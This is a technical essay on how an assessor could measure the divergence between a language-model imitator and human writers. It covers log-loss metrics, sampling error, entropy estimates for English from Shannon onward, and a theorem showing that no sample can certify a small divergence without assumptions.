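A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Log losses per token are not comparable between models with different tokenizers. If one model has a loss of 2.5 nats on each of 1,000 tokens and another has 3 nats on each of 800, the second looks worse but has the lower total, 2,400 nats instead of 2,500. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual conversion:

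bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (nats per token / log 2)

If the illustrative replies average 4,500 bytes, a loss of 2,500 nats is 0.80 bits per byte. Bits per character work just as well, as long as both models are scored on the same text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, object that bits per byte are not neutral either. They looked at untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, such a model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, though it has learned nothing at any size. They also prove that no metric can have all of three desirable properties: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte have the first two. These are the two an assessor needs, because untrained models with different vocabularies really do produce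 different text, and their divergences from humans really do differ. (A lower score still doesn't guarantee better output.)

Several token sequences can spell the same text, but the usual log loss counts only the one the tokenizer produces. It therefore measures the divergence over token sequences, which is never smaller than the divergence over text.

The assessor should score each reply as a whole, from the first token to the end marker, with everything the human had seen as context. Cutting long texts into pieces raises the log loss, because models predict better with more context. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base needed 0.136 fewer bits per byte at 16 to 32 kilobytes into a scientific paper than at 1 to 2 kilobytes. Leaving tokens out lowers the total log loss. Tseng and colleagues had to skip the first token of every sentence because their models had no start marker. This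 does no harm when comparing perplexities, but the total log loss given by the chain rule includes the first token.

Rounding error also matters at the required precision. Near 2.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, which is 240 times the permitted divergence per token.

### People, replies and tokens

With a standard deviation of 300 nats, the mean log loss of 1,000,000 independent replies has a standard error of 300/√1,000,000 = 0.3 nats. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2,499.4 to 2,500.6 nats. Reducing the standard error to 10⁻⁶ nats would require (300/10⁻⁶)² = 9 × 10¹⁶ replies, which eight billion people each writing 100 replies a day would take about 308 years to produce. Even with that smaller error, the assessor wouldn't know the human entropy.

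The calculation is right only if the replies are independent. Tokens within a reply are not independent, because a reply on an unusual subject is hard to predict throughout. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats whole documents as the independent units in its error bounds. But replies by the same person are not independent either, because some people are more predictable than others.

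Survey statisticians have a formula for this effect. If each person contributes m replies, and the log losses of two replies by the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent replies. If the million replies come from 10,000 people who wrote 100 each, and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large and the standard error 3.3 times as large. Collecting more replies from the same people would hardly help, because it can't bring the standard error below 0.95 nats.

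| Unit treated as independent (illustrative numbers) | Standard error per reply |
|---|---|
| A billion tokens, each with a standard deviation of 3 nats | 0.095 nats |
| A million replies | 0.3 nats |
| 10,000 people with 100 replies each, ρ = 0.1 | 0.99 nats |

The assessor doesn't need to know ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which can be computed directly from the data. The assessor subtracts the overall mean from each reply's log loss, adds up the differences for each person, squares each person's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of replies. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but 1.10 times on another such test, so the difference is hard to guess in advance.

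Qiu measured how often the usual 95% intervals contain the true score. The scores were success rates on maths problems, not log losses, but the same statistics apply. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the intervals were just as wide but contained it only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustering, raised this to 85%, still below 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. An assessor with a million replies from ten people would have the same problem. When Qiu estimated ρ from other data and widened the intervals accordingly, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

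Binz and colleagues used single responses as the unit when they compared Centaur with Llama, the language model they had built it from. On 992,867 responses, they reported a t-statistic of 144 with 1,985,732 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are twice the number of responses minus two, so the test treated all the responses as independent and the two models' losses as unrelated samples. But the responses came from about 6,000 people, or roughly 165 each. If ρ were 0.1, the t-statistic would drop to about 35. Centaur would still clearly be the better predictor, but the confidence interval would be about four times as wide, which matters when testing whether a divergence is below a threshold.

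### Near-zero probabilities

If a human writes a token to which the imitator gives zero probability, the log loss on that token is infinite, and so is the average over the billion tokens in the test. This happens in practice because many systems draw only from the most probable tokens. Suppose a system keeps only the top 95% of the probability. If its probabilities before the cutoff are accurate, humans choose an excluded token up to once in 20 times, and almost every 1,000-token reply has an infinite log loss. The assessor has to score the distribution the system uses, including any such cutoff.

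Extremely small probabilities cause a problem that is harder to detect. Suppose one human reply in ten million incurs an extra 20,000 nats of log loss. These replies add 0.002 nats to the true mean, which is 2,000 times the tolerance. But a sample of a million replies has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and then neither the mean nor the standard deviation reveals the problem. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a language model's log loss has no upper limit and no well-understood tail behaviour, so one can't assume that such replies don't exist.

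Their remedy is a probability floor. At every token they mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

q′(x) = (1 − α) q(x) + α/V

The log loss of any token is then at most log(V/α) nats, and the floor adds at most −log(1 − α), or about α, to it. With V = 50,000 and α = 10⁻⁶, the maximum is 24.6 nats per token, or 24,635 for a 1,000-token reply, and the floor adds at most 0.001 nats per reply. Mixing in the uniform distribution once for a whole document is less effective, according to Lotfi and colleagues. A single token with zero probability under the model would then raise the log loss of the whole reply to that of 1,000 random tokens.

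If the losses are capped, one can calculate error limits that hold however the losses are distributed. By Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the cap, the true mean is at most 30 nats above the observed mean with 95% confidence, provided the replies are independent. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed standard deviation, gives about 1 nat. The usual normal approximation gives 0.5 nats.

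A larger α lowers the cap but adds more to the log loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) works out the α that best balances the two. For the Hoeffding limit here, that α is about 0.0012, which lowers the limit to about 23 nats above the observed mean, including what the floor adds. But an imitator with this floor would put at least one random token into 70% of its replies.

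The floor therefore changes which imitator the assessor is measuring, so the result applies to a deployed system only if that system uses the floor too. At α = 10⁻⁹, the chance of at least one random token in a reply is 10⁻⁶, and the floor can also add 10⁻⁶ nats to the log loss, so the floor alone could use up the whole tolerance. A coarse floor can increase the loss substantially. Compression programs have to round probabilities, and they can't round any token's probability down to zero. When *Nacrith* switched to finer, 24-bit rounding, the compressed size of a megabyte of Wikipedia text fell from 1.817 to 1.300 bits per byte.

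### What a better model proves

The log loss alone gives only an upper limit on the divergence, and a useless one, since all it establishes is that the divergence is at most about 2,500 nats. A second model makes it possible to prove something in the other direction. Let q₁ be the imitator, q₂ a rival model and H the human entropy. If both have finite log losses on the same human replies, then

L(q₁) − L(q₂) = [H + KL(p‖q₁)] − [H + KL(p‖q₂)] = KL(p‖q₁) − KL(p‖q₂) ≤ KL(p‖q₁)

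Subtracting the rival's loss from the imitator's cancels the entropy and leaves the difference between their forward KLs. This gap is at most the imitator's forward KL, because the rival's can't be negative. For the illustrative rival with a loss of 2,480 nats, the gap is 20 nats.

Since both models score the same replies, the assessor should subtract their losses reply by reply and calculate the standard error of the differences, as Miller recommends for any comparison of two models. A reply that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting removes this shared difficulty. In the illustrative case, suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of 300 nats and the correlation between them is 0.99. The differences then have a standard deviation of 300 × √(2 × 0.01) = 42 nats, and their mean has a standard error of 0.042 nats, compared with 0.42 if one ignores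 the pairing. If clustering by person makes the standard error 3.3 times as large, it rises to 0.14 nats, and the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the divergence is at least 19.8 nats, which means the imitator has failed by a factor of nearly 20 million.

Tan and colleagues published losses that allow the same calculation for real models. On news articles, Gemma-4-31B compressed the text to 7.46% of its original size and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to 8.25%. The gap of 0.79 percentage points is 0.063 bits per byte, so over 4,500 bytes Qwen's divergence from the journalists is at least about 197 nats. On mathematics papers, Gemma compressed the text to 5.98% and Qwen to 5.78%, so Gemma's divergence from the mathematicians is at least about 50 nats over the same length. These are point estimates from 500 texts per category, so each needs a paired standard error. Still, both models seem to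 be far above a tolerance of a millionth of a nat.

Training a rival model can take little compute. Binz and colleagues turned Llama into Centaur in five days on a single graphics processor, adding 0.15% to its parameters. On held-out participants, Centaur's log loss was 0.44 nats per choice and Llama's was 0.58. Llama's divergence from these people is therefore at least about 0.14 nats per choice, or 25 nats for someone who makes 178 choices, the average in the dataset. This gap is expected, because Llama's developers didn't train it to imitate people in psychology experiments.

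Contamination is especially harmful here because it can also make the imitator look worse. If the rival was trained on the test replies, its loss may be lower than the human entropy, and the imitator can fail without having diverged. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists losses on the test portion of the Pile of 0.542 bits per byte for LLaMA-3.1 405B and 0.638 for Qwen2.5 72B. The gap would put Qwen's divergence at at least 299 nats per 4,500 bytes. But the Pile had been public for years, and LLaMA may have been trained on more of it. The choice of rival can also bias the result. An assessor who tries 80 rivals and keeps the best will choose partly by luck, so it is safer to pick the rival on one half of the replies and measure the gap on the other.

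This method can show that an imitator fails but never that it passes. The gap equals the imitator's divergence minus the rival's, and the rival's is unknown. If the two models have equal losses, both may be perfect, or both may be 100 nats away from the humans. Trying more rivals can't show that the imitator passes either, because all of them may miss the same regularities in human behaviour, and adding test replies only makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

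## Estimating the entropy of human language and behaviour

The assessor needs a lower bound on the human entropy to show that the imitator passes. Researchers have been estimating the entropy of English since the mid-twentieth century, but nearly all their methods give either an upper bound or an extrapolation that could be too high or too low.

### Guessing games

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) first estimates entropy from letter frequencies. A choice among 26 equally likely letters takes log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. Accounting for how often English uses each letter lowers this to 4.14 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two to about 3.3. Each figure is an upper bound on the entropy with more context, because extra context can't make the next letter harder to predict on average. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer strings,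 and there is soon too little text to estimate their frequencies anyway, since most long strings occur only once.

Shannon therefore used people's knowledge of their own language. A person saw the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next letter or space until they got it right, then moved on to the next. Shannon recorded only how many guesses each symbol took. In one passage, the guesser got 79 of 102 symbols right the first time. The list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the text from it.

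Let qᵢ be the share of letters that took i guesses, and F the entropy of the next letter given the context. Shannon proved that

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The right-hand side is the entropy of the guess numbers, ignoring the context, and it is a valid upper bound however badly the person guesses. The left-hand side comes from drawing the shares as a row of bars of decreasing height and cutting the picture into horizontal layers. A layer that spans the first i bars is a choice among i equally likely options, so its entropy is log i, and the layer makes up i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) of the total. The left-hand side is the average entropy of these layers, and a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts.

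The assessor wants this lower bound, but it holds only if the guesser always names the letters in order of their true probabilities. Suppose someone who doesn't recognise the digits of π tries to guess them. Each digit is equally likely to take any number of guesses from one to ten, so the formula gives a "lower bound" of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per digit. The true entropy is zero, because anyone who knows the rule can predict every digit. Shannon acknowledged that he had proved the bound only for an ideal guesser, but rough calculations persuaded him that the bound was loose enough to make up for human mistakes.

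With 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. They are based on guesses of 100 letters from one biography of Thomas Jefferson. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* recalculates the upper bound from the same counts and gets 1.24 bits, or 1.43 after smoothing out the irregular counts for rare guess numbers.

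Even a perfect guesser would leave a large gap between the lower bound and the true entropy. For the erratic person in the email example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the lower bound is 0.798 nats and the true entropy is 1.030. Subtracting the bound from the log loss of 1.055 shows only that the divergence is at most 0.257 nats, about ten times its true value. Over 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.232 nats per token between the bound and the entropy would add up to 232 nats.

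Later experiments used more people than Shannon's, whose only guesser, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report, was his wife. Their *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* collected 172,954 predictions online from 683 people, who guessed letters in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. To test the effect of sample size, they drew smaller samples from this data. With 100 guessing sessions, 90% of the estimated upper bounds fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and the average was 1.34. With 1,000 sessions, the average rose to 1.41. Small samples miss rare and surprising letters, so the upper bounds estimated from them, possibly including Shannon's, tend to be too low.

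The study's final estimate of 1.22 bits comes from keeping the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context. Sessions were ranked by their average number of guesses, which is close to what the estimate measures, so some of the drop from 1.41 to 1.22 probably reflects easy sentences and lucky guessers. The study also could not stop participants from looking up the sentences online.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is too large for people to guess token by token. Ren and colleagues already consider the guessing game practically impossible for Chinese, where one prediction could take thousands of guesses. The assessor could have people guess the letters of the replies instead, but a bound for letters with 100 letters of context can't serve as a lower bound for letters late in a 4,500-character reply, because the extra context may make them easier to predict.

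### Betting on the next letter

Counting guesses throws away information, because it doesn't record how confident the guesser was. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet instead, in 1978. The bettor starts with one dollar and, before each letter, divides all the money among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 times its value and the other stakes are lost. If the bettor puts a fraction b of the money on the correct symbol, the capital is multiplied by 27b. After n letters it has grown to some amount S, and

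log 27 − (1/n) log S = average of −log b

The right-hand side is the bettor's log loss. The bettor acts as an imitator of the author, so the result is an upper bound on the entropy. At 1.3 bits per letter, a dollar would grow to about 10⁷⁸ dollars over 75 letters.

According to Ren and colleagues, twelve people bet on one 75-letter sentence from the Jefferson biography and scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter. Two others bet on 220 letters of a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. Combining the participants' bets gave estimates between 1.25 and 1.35, which Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, considered the most reliable to date. But betting is hard work, and when Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before the end.

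### Compression and repeated strings

Any compression program also gives an upper bound on entropy, and better programs give tighter bounds. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, tested several on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of English printed in 1961. The standard Unix program of the time needed 4.43 bits per character. Their own model, which predicts each word from the two before it using counts of word sequences in 583 million words of other text, needed 1.75. These figures cover all 95 printable characters, including capitals and punctuation, whereas Shannon used only letters and spaces.

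Brown and colleagues also warned that a bound of this kind is easy to invalidate. Limiting their model to the characters that occur in the test text would have noticeably lowered the cross-entropy, but the result would no longer have been an upper bound on the entropy of English. They challenged others to improve on their figure of 1.75 bits. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, used a compression method that predicts each character from the ones just before it, and reached 1.46 bits after training it on other text, as Kontoyiannis reports.

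Kontoyiannis used a method that needs no model of the language. At each position in a long text, the method finds the shortest string starting there that has not occurred earlier. If 01100 is followed by 101, for example, the string 10 has already occurred but 101 has not, so the length is 3. These strings tend to be longer in more predictable text. In a text of N characters with entropy H per character, their typical length is about (log N)/H. To estimate H, one averages the ratio of length to log N over many positions and takes the reciprocal.

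The results were 0.92 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.77 for Jane Austen and 2.15 for James Joyce. These estimates approach the true entropy as the text grows, provided that the statistics of the text don't change along the way and that every character keeps some minimum chance of appearing, whatever came long before. Kontoyiannis finds the second condition plausible for English. The estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds, and there is no guarantee of how close they are for a text of a given length. The estimate for the Bible was still falling, from 1.46 bits with 10,000 characters to 1.10 with 400,000 and 0.92 with 800,000.

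Kontoyiannis likes the method partly because a match can lie arbitrarily far back in the text, but the matching strings themselves are short. The illustrative test set contains 4.5 billion bytes, and log₂ of that is 32. If the entropy is near the imitator's log loss of 0.80 bits per byte, the strings are about 32/0.80 = 40 bytes long, or nine tokens. Such an estimate would hardly change if the last paragraph of a reply depended on the first.

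Kontoyiannis also applied his estimator to single sentences by Austen, cut to 75 letters like the one in the betting experiment. The estimates for five of them ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits, so an estimate from one sentence may reflect that sentence more than English in general.

### Language models as estimators

A language model can play Shannon's game for much longer than a person, and it assigns a probability to every token. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models to measure how the log loss per character changes with the amount of preceding text. Three were public models from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta and Alibaba, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the fourth on less than a hundredth as much data. The main test used 30,000 long documents from C4, a public collection of web pages.

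Shannon thought the entropy was approaching a plateau at about 100 letters of context. In the web text, the loss of all four models was still falling at about 10,000 characters. With more than 1,000 characters of context, three of the models agreed almost perfectly. They may all have reached the entropy, or they may all fail to capture the same patterns. The fourth model's training gives some reason to suspect the latter. Its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. If models learn long-range structure last, the public models may not have fully learned it either.

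Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance and found that in web text, a character carries a little information about others thousands of characters away. The falling curves therefore probably reflect a real property of the text. They may fall because a reader who has seen more of a page knows more about its subject and style.

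Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their curve seemed to level off. This plateau could mean that poems have little long-range structure, or that the models haven't learned to use it. A plateau is more likely to mislead an assessor than a falling curve, because it is easily mistaken for the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

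The illustrative replies are 4,500 characters long, well within the range where the web-text curve is still falling, so an estimate from shorter contexts would be too high for them.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the entropy of fiction from 925 Reddit stories. The researchers ran the model Llama-3.3-70B on the stories, plotted each story's total log loss against its length, and fitted a straight line. The slope was 2.56 nats per token, or 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character using the paper's range of three to four characters per token. This estimate may not even be a valid upper bound on the entropy, because the stories come from a dataset published in 2018 and Llama may have seen them in training.

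The same paper derives a second figure without using token probabilities. A language model splits each story into a few coherent chunks, splits those again, and continues down to single tokens. If each chunk splits into at most four parts and all possible splits are equally likely, the resulting tree has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the first figure of 2.56. If a fixed procedure derives the tree from the text, the tree can't have more entropy than the text, so its true entropy would provide the missing lower bound. But the 2.5 figure assumes equally likely splits, and if real stories divide more regularly, their trees have less entropy by an unknown amount.

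### Does the entropy per character vanish?

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's results in 1990 and proposed that the total entropy of n characters grows roughly like √n. The entropy per character would then fall like 1/√n, and the entropy rate, its limit for very long texts, would be zero. A long enough text would eventually become almost perfectly predictable.

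The same paper considers the original conjecture too strong. The usual version today adds a term that grows in proportion to the length:

H(n) = hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here h is the entropy rate, which may be positive. *L²M* (2025), a paper on long-context models, states this version in terms of the information shared by the two halves of a text, H(first half) + H(second half) − H(whole). The hn terms cancel, because hn/2 + hn/2 − hn = 0, so evidence that distant parts of a text depend on each other supports the second term but gives no information about h.

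Measurements have not settled whether the entropy rate of language is zero. Scheibner and colleagues find their curves consistent with a limit of zero, though the fall is much slower than short contexts would suggest. Ren and colleagues don't rule out zero either. They fitted three curves to the upper bounds from all their participants and obtained limits of 1.35, 1.39 and 1.57 bits. The last is impossible because the limit can't exceed the 1.41 bits they had already measured with 70 letters. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) compares two laws for how entropy grows with length, a power law and a slower-growing power of the logarithm, and finds them hard to tell apart at the lengths available.

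The assessor needs only the entropy of a 1,000-token reply, not the limit, but that entropy also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that the entropy of the next character falls like 1/√n over the first 100 characters and reaches 0.7 bits, which is within Shannon's bounds. If it stays at 0.7 bits after that, a reply of 4,500 characters has an entropy of about 2,230 nats, and the imitator's divergence is 270 nats. If it keeps falling like 1/√n, the entropy is about 650 nats and the divergence is 1,850 nats. The two curves are identical over the first 100 characters, so measurements over that range can't distinguish them.

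### The irreducible loss in scaling laws

Developers know from experience that log loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. They train models with different numbers of parameters N on different numbers of tokens D and fit a formula such as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E, the irreducible loss. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes the usual fitting method, which adjusts all five constants to match the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses as closely as possible, with a penalty that gives outliers less weight than squared errors would. Like many others, the paper equates E with the entropy of natural text.

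Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this formula in 2022, together with a model called Chinchilla, and put E at 1.69 nats per token. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and got 1.82. Over a 1,000-token reply, the difference adds up to 130 nats.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) made a newer estimate in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* by testing 28 groups of models from five families on web text collected in August 2026. The best fit was E = 0.317 nats per byte, and values from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted almost as well. They capped the range at 0.334, the loss of the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. For a 4,500-byte reply, the capped range is 1,171 to 1,502 nats. They describe the range as a check on how sensitive their results are to E, not as a confidence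 interval.

The fitted value depends heavily on the assumed curve. Take three invented models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and losses of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.5 nats per token. If N is the number of parameters in billions, both of these curves pass exactly through all three points:

L = 2.1 + 0.9 N^(−0.176)

L = 1.5 + 6/(4 + log₁₀ N)

The first puts the entropy at 2.1 nats per token and the second at 1.5, a difference of 600 nats per reply. Yet for the next model, ten times larger, they predict losses of 2.37 and 2.36. Few developers could tell these losses apart reliably, and the test would take ten times as much computing power as their largest model so far.

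Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that the Chinchilla formula often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. They prefer to vary either N or D while holding the other fixed, which gives a different E for each fixed value. They also find that leaving E out of the formula can make the exponent less than half as large as it should be. An error in either the exponent or E therefore causes an error in the other.

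Barkeshli and colleagues describe a case where E is certain to be the entropy. If each symbol depends only on the one before, and the predictor counts how often each pair occurs, the expected loss is the entropy plus a term that shrinks like 1/D. The proof works because the predictor can represent the true process exactly. Nobody has shown the same result for neural networks and human writing. If every model in a fit misses the same regularity, the resulting divergence never shrinks and is included in E. E can therefore be higher than the true entropy, and it can also be lower if the fit uses the wrong curve.

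E also depends on the data. It depends on the tokenizer too, unless it is measured per byte, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do. In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.479 nats per byte on C4 and 0.395 on the newer web text. Over 4,500 bytes the difference is 379 nats, even though the model is the same and both datasets are web pages. They had at one stage assumed an irreducible loss of 0.4365 for C4, but GLM-4.5-Base had a lower loss, 0.4174. Either the assumed value was too high or the model had memorised some of the pages, which date from 2019.

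If one accepts the fit anyway, Qwen2.5-72B is 0.078 nats per byte above the fitted E, and the excess in that family shrinks with parameter count N as N^(−0.222). If the law held that far, a model would need about 10⁴⁹ parameters to bring the excess down to the assessor's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ nats per reply, which is about a tenth of the number of atoms in the Earth.

### Behaviour other than writing

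The same methods work for any behaviour recorded as a series of choices. For example, Binz and colleagues measured a log loss of 0.44 nats per choice for Centaur, which is an upper bound on the average entropy of choices in their psychology experiments, given the model's input. For someone who makes 178 choices, the bound is about 78 nats. Centaur's divergence over those choices would be about 7 nats if the true average entropy were 0.40 nats per choice, and about 25 nats if it were 0.30.

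Counting how often people choose each option could also work for small problems like these, but not for most of a chess game. Each turn has few legal moves, but most positions after the opening are new. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested language models on records of online chess games and measured how much the models' outputs differed. That difference is not an estimate of the players' entropy.

For continuous actions such as steering, the entropy depends on how finely one measures. Recording an angle with one more binary digit adds about 0.69 nats per reading to both the entropy and the log loss. The divergence, which is the log loss minus the entropy, stays roughly the same once the measurement is fine enough. An assessor who takes an entropy estimate from one study and a log loss from another has to check that both used the same rounding.

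### The estimates compared

The table converts the estimates for text into figures for the illustrative reply of 1,000 tokens and 4,500 characters, counting one byte per character. The figures from the stories use three to four characters per token.

| Estimate | What it gives | Bits per character | Nats per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, guessing with 100 letters of context | Lower bound, for an ideal guesser | 0.6 | 1,870 |
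| Shannon, same experiment | Upper bound | 1.3 | 4,050 |
| Cover and King, betting | Upper bound | 1.25–1.35 | 3,900–4,210 |
| Brown and colleagues, word counts | Upper bound | 1.75 | 5,460 |
| Kontoyiannis, repeated strings, Bible to Joyce | Estimate that converges under assumptions | 0.92–2.15 | 2,870–6,710 |
| Ren and colleagues, guessing | Extrapolated upper bound | 1.22 | 3,810 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Reddit stories | Upper bound, if the stories were new to the model | 0.92–1.23 | 2,880–3,840 |
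| Chinchilla, original fit and re-fit | Extrapolation | 0.54 and 0.58 | 1,690 and 1,820 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, fitted E | Extrapolation | 0.38–0.48 | 1,170–1,500 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, best model | Upper bound | 0.48 | 1,500 |

Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits is higher than the loss of 0.48 bits that a model achieved on recent web text. The two figures are compatible because the texts and alphabets differ, and the model could use up to about 1,000 tokens of context, while Shannon's guesser had 100 letters. But an assessor who used 0.6 bits as the lower bound for the web text would have calculated a negative divergence for the model.

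Much of the spread in the table reflects real differences between texts. Joyce, for example, is less predictable than the Bible. An assessor should worry instead about the differences between estimates for the same text. The two Chinchilla fits used the same formula and mostly the same data, but they differ by 0.13 nats per token, which is 130 million times the illustrative imitator's tolerance of 10⁻⁹ nats per token. The range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give for one set of web pages is 0.33 nats per token wide, or 330 million times the tolerance.

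For the illustrative replies, Shannon's lower bound would put the imitator's divergence at no more than 2,500 − 1,870 = 630 nats. Even this weak result would require assuming that the guesser is ideal, that the replies are as unpredictable as a biography of Jefferson, and that more than 100 letters of context wouldn't improve the guesses. More test replies wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions, because without any assumptions about how people write, no method can guarantee a useful lower bound on the entropy of such long replies from a realistic number of samples.

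## Why no sample can certify a small divergence without assumptions

To certify that the imitator passes, the assessor needs a lower bound on the human entropy that holds with a stated probability. A theorem shows that no method can provide a useful bound from any feasible number of replies unless the assessor also assumes something about how people write.

### The theorem

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that take N independent samples from a source and output a lower bound on its entropy. They require the method to be distribution-free, which means that its bound must be correct with high probability, say 99%, whatever the source. A method can meet this requirement by always outputting zero, and the theorem limits how much better it can do. For N of at least 50 and any source at all, the output exceeds

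2 log N + 5 nats

at most 2.4% of the time. (In general, the output exceeds log(2kN²) with probability at most δ + 1.01/k, where δ is the method's error rate and k is any whole number from 2 up. The figures above use δ = 0.01 and k = 74.)

With the illustrative million replies, the assessor can certify at most about 33 nats of entropy, even though the true entropy may be close to 2,500 nats. The smallest divergence the assessor can certify is therefore about 2,500 − 33 = 2,467 nats per reply, compared with a target of 10⁻⁶.

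| Human replies (illustrative) | Highest certifiable entropy, in nats | Lowest certifiable divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 33 | 2,467 |
| A billion | 46 | 2,454 |
| A trillion | 60 | 2,440 |

Increasing the sample from a million replies to a trillion raises the certifiable entropy by only 28 nats. The assessor would need about 10⁵⁴² replies for it to reach 2,500 nats.

An actual method can come close to this limit. If no two of the million replies are identical, no single reply can be very common, and that is enough to certify an entropy of roughly 24 nats.

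### The proof

Suppose we draw K = 100N² replies from any human population before the test begins, which gives a list of 10¹⁴ replies in the example. A second, hypothetical population replies only by picking entries from this list at random. Its entropy is at most log K, or 32.2 nats, because a source with K possible outputs has the highest entropy when all of them are equally likely.

The assessor receives N replies without knowing which population they come from. If the second population picks N different entries, the assessor gets N independent draws from the human distribution, just as it would from the first population. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of replies, and each pair has a 1/K chance of coming from the same entry, so the chance that any entry is picked twice is less than N²/(2K), which is 0.5%.

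When the replies come from the second population, any output above log K is wrong, so a method that is right at least 99% of the time can exceed log K at most 1% of the time. The first population's replies look the same except in 0.5% of cases, so the method exceeds log K at most 1.5% of the time there, even if the true entropy is 2,499 nats.

Bounding the divergence directly, without estimating the entropy, has the same problem. The imitator's average log loss over the 10¹⁴ entries is about 2,500 nats, as it is for human replies in general, so its divergence from the second population is at least 2,467 nats. A method whose upper limits are valid for every population must output at least that much for the second population, and so it nearly always does for the first, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the first population.

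Total variation distance can't be certified this way either. Given the mean and standard deviation of the log loss, at least 98% of the replies on the list are ones the imitator would practically never write. The distance between the imitator and the second population is therefore at least 0.98, so no distribution-free method can reliably certify an upper bound below 0.98.

### Methods that read the replies

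McAllester and Stratos state their entropy theorem for methods that use only repeat counts (how many replies occur once, how many twice, and so on). In their proof, they also replace the human distribution with a low-entropy one, but they construct it differently. They keep the kN² most probable replies as they are and spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN². The repeat counts hardly change, but the rarest replies disappear, and somebody who read the sample might notice.

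Valiant and Valiant (2017) explain in *Estimating the Unseen* why theorists usually work with repeat counts. Renaming the outcomes doesn't change the entropy, so the repeat counts contain all the relevant information for a statistician who knows only the outcomes' names. An assessor who can read English knows more than the names and could, for instance, run a language model on the replies or ask people how original they seem.

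The argument about the randomly drawn list also applies to methods that use a language model or a panel of judges, because every entry on the list is a genuine human reply. Unless an entry comes up twice, the model or panel receives the same input from both populations and can't tell them apart. The assessor could rule out the second population only by assuming beforehand that people don't reply from such a list.

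The theorem has no counterpart for upper bounds on entropy, because any predictor's log loss is an upper bound. A lower bound of 2,499 nats would mean that no predictor could ever achieve a log loss below 2,499 nats. McAllester and Stratos therefore compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and find it unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

### Replies too rare to appear in the sample

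Rare replies are a simpler reason that no sample can certify a small divergence. If the imitator gives zero probability to a reply that humans write once in a billion times, the forward KL is infinite, but a sample of a million human replies has only a 0.1% chance of including that reply. A distribution-free upper limit on the forward KL must therefore be infinite for any imitator that gives zero probability to some possible reply.

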